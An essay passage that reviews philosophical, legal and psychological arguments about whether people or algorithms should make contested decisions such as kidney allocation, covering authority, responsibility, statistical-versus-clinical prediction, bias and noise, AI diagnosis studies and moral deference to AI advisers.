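When the reasons don't settle a question, nobody can be better at following them, but an authority can still be useful. Neither side of the road is the correct one to drive on, yet everyone has reason to follow a rule that picks one. Similarly, if two surgeons would decide the same hard case in opposite ways, patients may have reason to want a common rule. Indeterminacy then supports having some authority, but that authority could be a legislature, a committee or a program.

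Raz adds an independence condition, under which an authority is legitimate only over matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Choosing a spouse is an exception, since most people would rather make their own mistake than have a stranger with excellent judgment choose for them. The philosopher Linda Eggert makes a related point in *Community Perspective*, an interview published by the research fellowship programme AI2050. She thinks some things may be valuable to do ourselves even if AI could do them better, and suggests self-governance and writing one's wedding vows as examples.

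This gives people a reason to keep certain decisions, whether or not those decisions have a right answer. But it only protects deciding for *oneself*. If I ought to choose my own career, a human careers adviser who makes the final choice violates the condition just as much as a program would. The surgeon who allocates the kidney is also deciding for other people. A can decide whether to accept the operation, and perhaps a community should decide for itself how much time spent waiting should count, but neither gives the surgeon the final say between A and B.

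Critics doubt that the service conception can explain political authority. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis fails to capture when a democratic government is legitimate. A usurper whose laws were slightly wiser than parliament's might pass the test, but most people would still think he had no right to rule. Other critics say Raz overlooks a special bond between rulers and the people they rule. Raz considers whether consent, or identifying with one's community, could create such a bond. A program cannot be a fellow citizen, but a public body that adopts its recommendations might still have such a bond with the people concerned.

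*Authority and Expertise* raises a more practical difficulty. An expert doesn't help people who find it as hard to identify her, or to follow her directives, as to assess the reasons themselves. In a society with many moral outlooks, citizens may have no reason to obey experts, or may have reason to obey different ones. The same would be true of moral programs. If A has good reason to trust one program and B another, neither program has authority over both.

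### When officials disagree about ends

Contrary to the popular argument, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Vincent Chiao argue in *Algorithmic Decision-Making When Humans Disagree on Ends* (2021) that disagreement about the purpose of a task is, at first sight, a reason to give it to a machine. When officials disagree, the result depends on which official gets the case, which the person affected usually cannot predict or control. A machine can instead combine the officials' views and apply the result to everyone. As Robinson quotes them, the promise of algorithms is to "facilitate consistency and predictability," not to resolve fundamental disagreements.

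If surgeons split like the survey's participants, about 53 in 100 would give the kidney to a patient in A's position, and the other 47 would give it to one in B's. A program that always followed the majority would choose A every time. The outcome would no longer depend on which surgeon was on duty, but B would have no chance of getting the kidney. A program could restore that chance with a weighted lottery, which would at least make the role of luck explicit. Fairness to people in B's position therefore depends on which rule the program follows, as well as on applying it uniformly.

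Robinson's paper is about which rule to use. What she calls moral solutions apply a moral theory, compromise solutions find a compromise, and epistemic solutions treat people's views as evidence. The more plausible moral solutions are based on principles that everyone accepts, or would accept under fair conditions. In one compromise solution, Freedman and colleagues asked people how patients' characteristics should count in kidney exchanges and used the answers to weight a matching algorithm. One popular epistemic solution is to choose the option with the highest expected moral value.

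The epistemic approach can lead a program to choose an option that the more probable theory opposes. Suppose that, based on people's views, a program assigns a 60 percent probability to a theory on which B has the better claim to the kidney and giving it to A would lose 10 units of moral value. It assigns a 40 percent probability to a theory on which A has the better claim and giving the kidney to B would lose 20 units. The expected loss is 0.6 × 10 = 6 for choosing A and 0.4 × 20 = 8 for choosing B, so the program gives the kidney to A. This assumes that one can measure losses under rival theories on a single scale, which is controversial.

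People who disagree about kidneys may also disagree about which of these solutions to use, and about how to decide that. Estlund raises a similar problem for Waldron. If a reasonable objection is enough to defeat a claim to authority, and reasonable people disagree about nearly everything in politics, including procedures, it is hard to see how any government could be legitimate. Waldron could avoid this by saying that an authority may be justifiable to people who still have reasonable objections to it. Robinson likewise accepts that a designer has to start without complete agreement.

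She proposes choosing whatever minimises moral risk, meaning the chance of making a moral mistake and how much would be lost by it. A vote that inferred people's views on healthcare from their Amazon purchases might be riskier than a system that consulted moral philosophers, but the vote might be safer if it used better information about the public's views. This advice is sensible but gives a designer limited help, because people who hold different moral theories will also measure the risks differently.

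Moral risk sometimes favours keeping a decision away from machines, as in Robinson's example of launching nuclear missiles. It can also count against human deciders when they make more or worse mistakes than machines. Robinson assumes throughout that there are moral facts, but she says that if there are none, compromise may be the only solution that makes sense. This is the closest she comes to drawing a conclusion from indeterminacy. It doesn't require a person to work out the compromise in each case, though it may require people to take part in reaching it. Robinson suggests that justice might rule out a program that only predicted the result of a fair procedure. On Waldron's and Christiano's views it surely would, because predicting people's votes, even accurately, doesn't give them a say.

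### Someone to answer for the decision

Many people object to machine deciders for a less theoretical reason. When a decision goes badly for someone, they want a person who can explain it, take the blame and, if necessary, lose their position. That still leaves open which decisions this person has to make.

*Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* (Alrawashdeh, 2023) distinguishes original decisions, such as writing the rules of a sport, from derivative ones, such as refereeing a match. Alrawashdeh imagines a nurse who sorts emergency patients using a hospital's guidelines. A young woman comes in with chest pain, and because the guidelines treat someone of her age and sex as low-risk, the nurse puts her far down the queue. She has a heart attack while waiting. Alrawashdeh argues that if the guidelines were flawed, the people who wrote them are responsible, since the nurse did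 his job correctly.

Alrawashdeh concludes that only moral agents should make original decisions. Following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, she holds that to blame someone is to have attitudes such as resentment towards them, which make sense towards a person who punches you but not towards a cat that bites you. She thinks that computers cannot be moral agents unless they become conscious and feel pleasure, pain and emotion. Until then, if a computer made an original decision, there would be nobody it made sense to resent. But she would let computers make derivative decisions, as long as these trace back to a person who accepts responsibility for them.

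In the kidney case, her argument requires people to choose *w* and *d* but lets a program do the rest. If both weights are 1, the program can show A that she scored 16 and B scored 23. The committee, unlike the program, can take responsibility for counting a dependent as a single point, and a minister can replace the committee if it can't give a good defence of that choice. A hospital can remove a program too, but that wouldn't punish the program.

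One weakness is that if forty people drew up the guidelines over ten years, nobody in particular may be responsible for them. If a surgeon signed the form at the end, A could name the surgeon in a complaint, but that would be the wrong person if the surgeon had to follow the guidelines.

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that someone must take responsibility for correct decisions too. A defendant facing life in prison, or a patient denied life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it will mean for them. She calls this bearing the moral weight. On her view, a machine can't do this even if it always reaches the same conclusion as a human expert, and neither does a doctor who merely reports the machine's conclusion. The patient is then denied recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect owed to people simply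 as persons. Susienka concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that public deliberation should determine which ones. She goes further than Alrawashdeh, who counts a judge's rulings as derivative.

The argument is persuasive about how A should hear the news, but it's harder to apply to the choice between A and B. Susienka emphasises duties that come from existing relationships, such as a doctor's duty of care to her patient. A and B have different doctors, each with that duty to her own patient. If either doctor decided, the other doctor's patient would have a legitimate complaint. These relationships seem to be a reason to give the choice to someone, or something, with no ties to either patient.

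Susienka also says that she deserves a judgment about her own case rather than a report about people like her. But the estimate that A would gain ten years of life is already based on people like A, and a surgeon would have to rely on it too. A surgeon can notice something unusual about A that the estimate omits, but that makes the surgeon more accurate, and Susienka's argument is meant to hold even if the machine is just as accurate.

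She also argues, following the philosopher John Dewey, that democracy needs citizens to have a sense of effective responsibility for their society, and that people who leave such judgments to machines may lose both that sense and the ability to make them. Latham-Gambi has a related worry that Waldron's focus on disagreement hides how much support a shared political life needs. This seems a good reason for citizens to keep arguing about how to allocate kidneys. It is a weaker reason for a surgeon to make each allocation, since most citizens would have no part in that anyway.

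### Authority over rules and authority over cases

People may therefore need to set the rules without deciding each case. Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, objects to courts that can strike down legislation, arguing that there is no reason to expect them to protect rights better than democratic legislatures do, and that their power is democratically illegitimate whatever its results. If a legislature debates the weights for allocating kidneys, votes on them and can change them next year, a program that applies them is carrying out a decision in which citizens had a say. An unelected surgeon who ignores the weights because she thinks waiting time matters more is, like those courts, replacing the citizens' view with her own.

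This is a serious problem for the popular argument, though the comparison is slightly unfair to the surgeon. Legislatures often give officials discretion on purpose, and a surgeon who uses such discretion has the same democratic backing as the program. Waldron also assumes a legislature that works reasonably well. If a software company picked the weights without telling anyone, the weights would have no more democratic backing than a surgeon's hunch. The objection shows that a legislature may choose either arrangement, so legitimacy alone doesn't require a human to decide each case.

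It can also be unclear what counts as following the voters' decision. Robinson quotes the researcher Seth Baum, who observes that different ways of combining individual views produce different aggregate views. Suppose three people vote on the kidney weights, and the hospital adopts the median answer for each weight.

| | Points per year of waiting | Points for a dependent | A's score | B's score | Who gets the kidney |
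|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 6 | 0 | 40 | 38 | A |
| Second voter | 0 | 12 | 22 | 20 | A |
| Third voter | 1 | 1 | 16 | 23 | B |
| Median weights | 1 | 1 | 16 | 23 | B |

Two of the three voters would give the kidney to A, but the rule they jointly adopted gives it to B. The program has applied the rule correctly, yet most of the people who made the rule think the result is wrong. They might still prefer to keep the rule, since voting on every kidney would be impractical and would let people favour patients they liked.

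One reply from defenders of human deciders is that rules don't settle every case. The father who only needs help with his shopping is a borderline dependent, and a program that sorts everyone into dependents and others will classify him even though nobody has decided how it should. A person might at least notice the gap. But the legislature could have the program refer such cases to a committee or award half the points. People need authority over how to fill the gaps, which is much less than authority over every case.

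Another reply is that building and running a system involves value judgments that no legislature made. Susienka gives the example of a bank that cares more about avoiding bad loans than about accuracy, and so accepts a program that turns away many borrowers who would have repaid. With kidneys, someone must decide how to predict the years of life gained. A program that learns from the records of patients who had poor care may predict fewer years for similar patients and move them down the list. This is a strong argument for public control over the design, but a surgeon who sees only the final scores would probably not detect the problem.

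People who apply a rule can also discover that it's a bad one. Susienka cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding's view that in a free society, any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. A surgeon who has to tell a tenth patient that a dependent counts for only one point may start to doubt the weights, and can report her doubts to the committee. She doesn't need the power to overrule the program to do this, but she does need to be close enough to the cases to see its effects.

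A further reply is that consent must remain revocable. Taken literally, this is too strict, since Estlund is right that most people never consented to their government. He relies instead on what he calls normative consent, the idea that an authority can bind people who would have been wrong to refuse it. A better version of the reply is that the public must be able to change the rule in practice. A legislature's right to abolish the program may be of little use if only the supplier understands it, or if the hospital no longer employs anyone who could allocate kidneys without it. Danaher's worry about opacity is most convincing in such cases.

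Changing the rule next year also won't help a patient who needed this kidney, which is an argument for letting someone stop a decision before it takes effect. Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, defends a similar power for courts. He thinks that both courts and legislatures should be able to veto laws that might reasonably be thought to violate fundamental rights, as an extra protection, and he doesn't claim that courts are better at defining vague rights. An extra veto makes sense where wrongly blocking an action does less harm than wrongly allowing it, as with a missile launch or a prison sentence. But a surgeon who blocks the kidney transplant to B must either give the organ to A or let it go to waste.

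## The view that people are owed the better decision, whoever makes it

The patient who goes without the kidney may care more about whether the decision was good than about who had the right to make it. Several American legal scholars similarly think that governments owe people a good decision, and don't owe them a human decision that is worse than the one a machine would have made.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) gives the fullest statement of this view. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Huq rejects every moral justification he considers for such a right. He tentatively proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, made by a tool that avoids flawed training data and respects due process, privacy and equality. The legal scholar Cary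 Coglianese endorses this conclusion in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, and thinks people may one day demand a right to machine decisions where these are better.

Insisting on human judgment can lead to worse decisions. Officials in Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave it up under pressure from residents, went back to human judgment, and found far fewer defective pipes.

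### Complaints that apply to people too

Huq argues largely by taking complaints about machines and asking whether people do any better. One complaint, which Danaher shares, is that machines are opaque. Huq replies that other people's minds are opaque too, and that a program can be tested. An auditor could remove the dependent from patient A's file, run the program again and see whether A still gets the kidney. A surgeon would have to guess whether the dependent had changed her own decision. This is a good reply as long as the supplier allows such tests.

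Another complaint is that programs are biased, as they often are. Coglianese points out that their biases can come from records of what people did, and that engineers can in principle correct a program mathematically. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) describe human decision-making as a set of algorithms too, arguably more complex and more open to abuse than digital ones.

The complaint about dignity is harder to assess. Huq imagines someone who has to ask an official for welfare. A powerful stranger hears about her failings, ranks her in a hurry and may dislike her. She might find an impersonal program less humiliating. This seems true of some people but not others, and Huq presents it only as a possibility. It also doesn't fully answer Susienka, who was concerned with whether anyone appreciates what the decision will mean for the patient, however the patient feels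 about it.

Huq also considers an objection like Susienka's, that machines judge people by statistics about others. He borrows an example about a laptop whose screen is blue 90% of the time. The owner is out, and believes the screen is blue now because it usually is. A friend walks past, looks at the screen and believes it is blue. If both are wrong, the owner was unlucky, but the friend's mistake suggests a problem with her eyesight. Huq accepts that evidence like the friend's matters for blame, and that punishing people on the basis of statistics would not deter them. But he notes that governments mostly use machine learning to make predictions, and that human officials also rely on generalisations. Allocating a kidney doesn't involve blaming either patient.

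These replies show that the complaints don't automatically favour people, but the complaints could still matter, since a machine could be more opaque or more biased than the person it replaced. Huq also treats accuracy as a property of a whole system of decisions, so "better" means better on average. One of his examples is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, until a conscientious official looked into it. A program that made fewer mistakes overall could still make one about her that an official would have avoided.

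Coglianese and Lai therefore want governments to judge, for each task, whether human or digital algorithms work better. The argument then depends on evidence about who decides better, and psychologists have been collecting it since long before machine learning.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed 20 studies and concluded that formulas led to better decisions than people did. In clinical prediction a person combines the available information in their head, while in statistical prediction a formula combines it. Either method can use information from any source, including a doctor's own observations.

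Meehl proposed two rules for a fair comparison. The person and the formula should have the same information, and researchers should not test a formula only on the cases they used to build it, since it may fit those cases by chance. Meehl returned to the subject with Robyn Dawes and David Faust in a 1989 article and a 1993 chapter in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*.

The chapter opens with a study of parole in Pennsylvania. Interviewers rated prisoners on such things as their risk of future crime, and the parole board followed the interviewers' recommendations in all but one of 743 cases. Within a year, about a quarter of the people released had failed, for example by committing a crime or absconding. None of the ratings predicted who would fail. The highest correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula using only type of offence, number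 of convictions and recent violations of prison rules reached 0.22, which is still poor. The researchers could follow only the roughly 85 percent of prisoners whom the board released, so the interviewers may have been better at spotting the worst risks than these figures suggest.

Another study suggests that experts can be good at spotting useful information but bad at combining it. Pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then untreatable, and rated each slide on nine features and on overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relationship with how long patients lived. A formula that combined the nine feature ratings predicted survival modestly well, but it depended on the pathologists to supply those ratings.

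The finding that people gather information well but combine it poorly is perhaps the most useful in the literature. It suggests that a hospital could have doctors judge how frail a patient is and use a formula to turn that judgment into a prediction.

Dawes tried something similar on applicants to graduate school at the University of Oregon. He found that a simple cut-off based on grades and test scores would have removed 55 percent of the applicants the admissions committee rejected, without removing anyone it accepted. The next year he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but secretly included some below it who seemed to have other strengths. They didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. This is good evidence that the formula saved the committee's time, but weaker evidence that it chose well,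 because the test was whether it agreed with the committee.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than clinicians. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and the clinicians did substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. In roughly half, there was little difference. The pattern did not depend on the task or on the clinicians' experience. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview, so meeting the person they are judging may not always help them.

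In 2013 Nathan Kuncel and colleagues made the same comparison for hiring and university admissions, and formulas came out ahead there too.

The advantage of formulas over clinicians is smaller and less uniform than its best-known advocates suggested. Meehl wrote in 1986 that of some 90 studies, hardly half a dozen showed even a weak tendency in favour of the clinician. But clinicians were well ahead in 6 to 16 percent of Grove's 136 studies, or about 8 to 22 of them. Dawes and colleagues attribute some exceptions to unequal information. In one study, a specialist predicted the outcomes of critically ill patients better than a scoring system did, but the specialist had examined the patients and the system had only a few measurements. A later version of the system beat such judgments. Still, a hospital choosing between a surgeon and an existing formula has to compare them as they are, including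 anything the surgeon notices that the formula leaves out.

### Why formulas win

Psychologists use the lens model to work out where human judgments go wrong. Suppose that a surgeon predicts how many years each of her patients will live with a new kidney, using cues such as age, weight and time on dialysis. Years later, the hospital knows how long they lived. This is the criterion, an independent outcome against which her predictions can be right or wrong. Her score, *r*, is the correlation between her predictions and the criterion. As Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, set out, this score breaks down into parts:

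*r* = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

*R*ₑ is the correlation between survival and the best formula that adds up the cues with fixed weights, so it measures how well the cues predict survival. *R*ₛ is the correlation between the surgeon's predictions and a similar formula fitted to those predictions. If she gave each cue the same weight every time, *R*ₛ would be 1. *G* is the correlation between the two formulas and measures how well her typical weights match the best ones. *C* covers anything she notices that neither formula captures, such as a telling combination of symptoms.

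If *C* is zero, the score is *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ. Suppose the surgeon's weights are nearly right (*G* = 0.9), the cues predict survival fairly well (*R*ₑ = 0.7), and she is not very consistent (*R*ₛ = 0.7). We then replace her with the formula fitted to her past predictions, which psychologists call a model of the judge.

| | *G* | *R*ₑ | *R*ₛ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.44 |
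| The model of the surgeon | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.63 |
| The best formula, fitted to survival itself | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |

The model of the surgeon uses no information that she lacks, and it copies her mistaken weights. It does better because it applies those weights the same way to every patient, while she may weigh things differently when she is tired or has just lost a similar patient.

She could make up the difference through *C* if her departures from the formula were insights rather than lapses. *C* would have to exceed about 0.37 in this example. Dawes and colleagues report that studies consistently found such departures to be unrelated to accuracy.

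In practice, copying a judge usually gains much less than the 0.19 in the table. Kaufmann and Wittmann list the results of 39 tasks in medicine, business, education and psychology. In most of them, the model of the judge beat the judge by less than 0.1, and in about a quarter it did worse. This may be because most judges are more consistent than the imaginary surgeon. If her *R*ₛ were 0.9, she would score 0.57, and the model would add only 0.06.

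*R*ₛ does not measure only consistency. A surgeon who gave the same answer every time she saw the same file would still score below 1 if she followed a complicated rule, such as one that considered weight only for older patients.

### Bias and noise

Mistakes can also be divided into bias and noise. Sunstein (2025), in *Imperfect Oracle*, compares bias to a scale that always shows people as heavier than they are. A noisy scale would give a different reading each time. For judgments of a quantity, the average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise.

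Suppose a patient will live 20 years with a new kidney. One surgeon predicts 13 years and another predicts 21. Their average is 17, which is 3 too low, so the bias is −3. Each prediction is 4 years from the average, so the noise is 4. The errors are 7 years and 1 year, and their squares, 49 and 1, average 25, which is the squared bias plus the squared noise (3² + 4²). A program that always predicted 17 would remove the noise and reduce the average squared error to 9. A program that always predicted 14 would be just as consistent, but its squared error would be 36, which is worse than the surgeons' average of 25.

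In *Governing by Algorithm?*, Sunstein (2022) argues that algorithms eliminate noise, which prevents unequal treatment as well as error, and that they can reduce bias because they don't rely on mental shortcuts. He accepts that they can also perpetuate discrimination. The claim about noise holds for a fixed formula, but a language model may give different answers to the same question. Once the noise has gone, any bias that remains affects everybody. A surgeon who underestimates how long certain patients will live affects only her own hospital, but a program can make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

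Whether an error counts as noise depends partly on one's point of view. *Noise*, a Los Angeles Review of Books review of the book Sunstein wrote with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, describes one judge who grants parole in 5 percent of cases and another who grants it in 95 percent of the same cases. Each judge is biased, but to a prisoner who doesn't know which one will hear his case, the difference between them is noise.

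Sunstein's favourite example is bail, where American judges must estimate whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime. His *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reports research by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. By using an algorithm, the strictest judges could jail as many people as they do now and reduce crime by 75.8 percent more, or they could keep the present reduction and jail only 48.2 percent as many people. Part of the explanation is what Sunstein calls Current Offense Bias. Judges give too much weight to the current charge, so they may release a shoplifter whose record shows that he is dangerous. Harvard Law School's *What AI's good at and what it's not* describes a talk in which he added that only 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm in a study by Crystal Yang.

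These are estimates, because nobody can observe what the people in jail would have done if a judge had released them. Huq, who is otherwise sympathetic, thinks the bail example is ambiguous, because the benefits depend on the reaction to a more precise tool from police and prosecutors, who may not use jail any less. Sunstein himself doubts that algorithms will be able to predict who will fall in love or when a revolution will start, because so much depends on chance encounters and on thoughts that people keep to themselves.

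### From equations to medical AI

Most of the classic studies concerned formulas with a few variables, and people had to collect the information first. Recent medical systems collect some of it themselves.

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that uses several AI agents as a simulated panel of doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier paper on the system, describes the test. Researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. A doctor or a machine starts with a short summary and has to ask for anything else, such as a symptom or a test result. A separate model holds the case file and reveals a finding only in answer to a specific request. The researchers score both the final diagnosis and the cost of the visits and tests.

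According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right in 83 percent of these very hard cases, while generalist doctors with reference materials were right in 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. This is a much larger difference than Grove and colleagues found. The system also chose its own questions, which weakens the division in which people gather the information and machines combine it.

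The comparison put the doctors at somewhat of a disadvantage because, as Сизов (2026) notes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, they were generalists working alone, while specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases. The same article reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying language models and some more from Microsoft's panel, and that Google and OpenAI have also announced systems that match or beat doctors. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish whether patients would end up healthier, and that a hospital study is planned.

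Even with these reservations, human diagnosis is getting hard to defend on grounds of accuracy. The better-decision argument would probably have been accepted already if medicine involved only diagnosis.

### When there is nothing to score against

Each of these studies had a known outcome to check judgments against, either whether the parolee returned to prison or which diagnosis the journal had published. No such outcome exists for the question of whether A or B has the better claim to the kidney.

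To apply the lens model, a researcher could give a surgeon hundreds of pairs of patients, fit a formula to her choices and calculate *R*ₛ. But *R*ₑ is a correlation with the criterion, so it is undefined when there is no criterion. So is *G*, which compares the surgeon's formula with the best formula for predicting the criterion. The researcher can still build a model of the surgeon that is more consistent than she is, but can't calculate scores like the 0.44 and 0.63 that made the model look like an improvement. Bias is also undefined, because it is the distance between the average judgment and the truth. Noise can still be measured by comparing judgments with one another.

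Huq excludes ethical questions from his argument, and Coglianese makes an exception for fundamental value choices. Huq's reason is mainly that the technology is limited, and his exclusion holds "until it is possible to settle morals by machine". He wrote this in 2020, and language models now answer moral questions fluently. But better technology would not remove the difficulty with the criterion, because researchers would have little to score a program's choice of B against, however capable the program was.

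One could use people's judgments as the criterion and score the program against, say, an ethics committee. One study in Kaufmann and Wittmann's collection used this kind of criterion outside ethics, scoring 13 physicians' ratings of heart failure against a single physician's judgment. Across the collection, models of judges were more successful with objective criteria than with subjective ones or test scores. Moral cases add a further problem. Scoring a surgeon against a committee shows how often she agrees with it, but counting her disagreements as errors assumes that the committee is right, when the accuracy test was supposed to help decide who should have the last word.

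Under normative uncertainty, where there is a right answer that nobody can check, removing noise can make decisions more accurate. Suppose one surgeon gives each year of waiting 1 point and another gives it 3. If there is a correct weight, replacing both with their average of 2 reduces the average squared error by exactly 1, whatever the correct weight is, even though nobody can observe the improvement. Averaging can't make the decisions more accurate if there is no correct weight.

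Even where there is a correct answer, this result doesn't extend to choices between two patients. Suppose surgeons split 53 to 47 in favor of patient A, and a program that follows the majority replaces them. Accuracy rises from 53 to 100 percent if A is the right choice, but falls from 47 percent to zero if B is. Consistency might still be valuable for fairness. Courtney Cox, a legal scholar, objects instead that the better-decision argument assumes we know what "better" is.

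People may also invent a criterion to support their argument that a program decides better. Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that automated decisions often rely too heavily on quantifiable data, and that this changes the nature of the decision. This can easily happen, as in the parole study, which counted both new crimes and technical violations of parole as failures, though most people would not regard them as equally serious. Likewise, a hospital that wanted to prove its program was better might score it on years of survival, because it has those figures, and quietly stop counting waiting time and dependents. The program could then be much more accurate than the surgeons by that measure, even though nobody had agreed that it was the right one.

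### How much of a moral dispute is factual

Supporters of the better-decision argument can reply that many disputes that look moral are partly about facts. People who disagree about bail may all want to prevent crime without jailing anyone unnecessarily, and disagree only about which defendants are dangerous. Better predictions would help them even if machines were never used to settle moral questions.

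Suppose everyone agrees that the scoring formula for kidneys should give 5 points for a dependent, but half the committee wants 1 point for each year of waiting and the other half wants 3. Let *g* be the number of years of life B would gain. With 1 point per year, A scores 20 and B scores *g* + 3, so B gets the kidney if *g* is more than 17. With 3 points, A scores 30 and B scores *g* + 9, so B gets it if *g* is more than 21.

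| Years that B would gain | 1 point per year of waiting | 3 points per year of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | A | A |
| 20 | B | A |
| 22 | B | B |

The two halves of the committee disagree about the patients only if *g* is between 17 and 21. Outside that range, they make the same choice even if they still disagree about the value of waiting. An error of a few years in predicting *g* could therefore lead them into a moral argument that an accurate prediction would have prevented, or keep them from having one that they ought to have.

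Predicting *g* is harder than predicting survival, because a gain is the difference between how long B would live with the kidney and how long without it, and nobody observes both. Huq describes a similar difficulty with hip replacements. Researchers used machine learning to predict which patients would live long enough to benefit from surgery, but could not use it to estimate how much surgery would help each patient, which they needed to know to rank those who would survive. Huq expected research on such causal questions to progress, and these questions at least have factual answers.

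Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, illustrates the limit of the reply with a self-driving car that must hit either one person or five. With good enough sensors, the car might calculate almost exactly how badly each person would be hurt, but its designer could still be unsure which rule it should follow. The kidney committee could likewise be unsure which rule to follow even if the best possible prediction confirmed that B would gain 20 years.

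## The view that AI could earn deference on moral questions

A committee that doesn't know which rule to follow could ask someone with better moral judgment. If it then adopts the adviser's rule without working out the reasons for itself, it is practising moral deference. Few people would object to a surgeon taking a radiologist's word about a scan, but many find it odd to take even a wise adviser's word that patient A has a better claim to a kidney than patient B. Philosophers disagree about whether this reaction reveals a real problem with moral deference. They have mostly considered human advisers, but their arguments apply fairly easily to machines.

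### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

David Enoch defends deferring to others on moral questions in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). In his example, he has usually supported his country's wars at first and regretted it later, while his friend Alon has seen the problems from the start. When they disagree about a new war, Enoch thinks he should go with Alon's view. He argues that he owes it to the people who would suffer in an unjust war to reduce the risk of wronging them, and that it would be self-indulgent to run a higher risk just to reach his own conclusion.

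The argument applies well to decisions about kidneys. Suppose a surgeon gets 80 out of 100 moral choices right and an adviser would get 90 right. If she insists on using her own judgment, she wrongs ten more patients than if she deferred to the adviser, and they are unlikely to feel that making the decision herself justified it.

Alison Hills objects in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that someone who defers forgoes moral understanding. To understand why A should have the kidney, the surgeon must be able to explain the reasons and apply them to new cases. If she has only been told the answer, she can't say whether it would change if A had no dependent. Hills also holds that an action has moral worth only when the person does it for the reasons that make it right. She doesn't object to asking for advice and then weighing it.

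Enoch's case for deference seems stronger than Hills's objection when a mistake would harm someone else. The surgeon can defer and try to understand the answer later, but the patient gets only one chance. Hills's objection is stronger over a whole career, because a surgeon who always deferred might lose the ability to notice when her adviser was wrong.

Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman have a similar worry about AI, which Yang (2026) describes in *Against Moral Deference*. They follow Aristotle in thinking that exercising practical wisdom is part of living well, so people lose something when machines take over decisions about hiring or loans, even if the machines decide more fairly. Yang thinks this worry assumes too much deference. On Yang's account, an advanced AI might deliberate well enough to control its own actions, but without feelings such as shame and pity it would not properly grasp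 what matters morally in a situation. It therefore couldn't bear responsibility, and people would have to stay involved. This is a better argument that people *should* stay involved than that they will, because people can remain responsible for a decision and still defer without thinking, as many drivers do with navigation apps.

Sarah McGrath raises a different difficulty in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). We can check a weather forecast against the next day's weather, but we have no comparable, independent way to check a moral expert. The surgeon can compare the adviser's answers with her own, but she will tend to trust advisers who already agree with her. Enoch's example has the same problem. He knows that Alon was right about past wars only because he later came to agree with him. His later agreement is some evidence in Alon's favour, but it relies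 on the judgment that Enoch has reason to distrust.

Testing an adviser on cases where everybody agrees would catch a program that gave kidneys to patients whose bodies would reject them, but it would reveal much less about contested cases. For example, two versions of the kidney formula give 5 points for a dependent, but one gives 1 point for each year of waiting and the other gives 3. Both favour B if B would gain forty years, and both favour A if B would gain only a month. Both could pass thousands of easy cases like these and still disagree about the original A and B, so the hospital couldn't use the results to choose between them.

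### An adviser that works from the user's own values

Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu avoid part of this problem in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018). They start from the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows all the relevant facts, has no stake in the outcome and is always consistent. Firth's observer would give everyone the same answer, but their artificial moral advisor would work from the user's own moral principles, collect the relevant information and suggest the option that best fits those principles. The user could always reject the suggestion.

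A surgeon might tell such an advisor that she cares about years of life and waiting time, and weighs a year of each equally. The advisor could work out that this favours B, and point out that she chose the patient who had waited longer in a similar case last month. She would then have to change her principles, admit a mistake, or find a relevant difference between the cases. Giubilini and Savulescu think this would strengthen people's moral autonomy, because bias, haste or ignorance often stops them from living up to their own values.

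The proposal is fairly modest, because the surgeon would defer to the advisor about what her values imply, which she can at least partly check, but not about which values to have. If she doesn't know how much a year of waiting should count, the advisor can show her that the answer decides the case, but it can't derive that weight from her principles. The user therefore still has to make the hard choices. The proposal is also only as good as the user's values, since an excellent advisor would help a bigot apply his prejudices more consistently.

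It suits private decisions better than public ones. If the surgeon's personal values determined who got the kidney, B could ask why those values were used instead of B's, which raises the problem of legitimacy again.

### Acting only where idealised wishes agree

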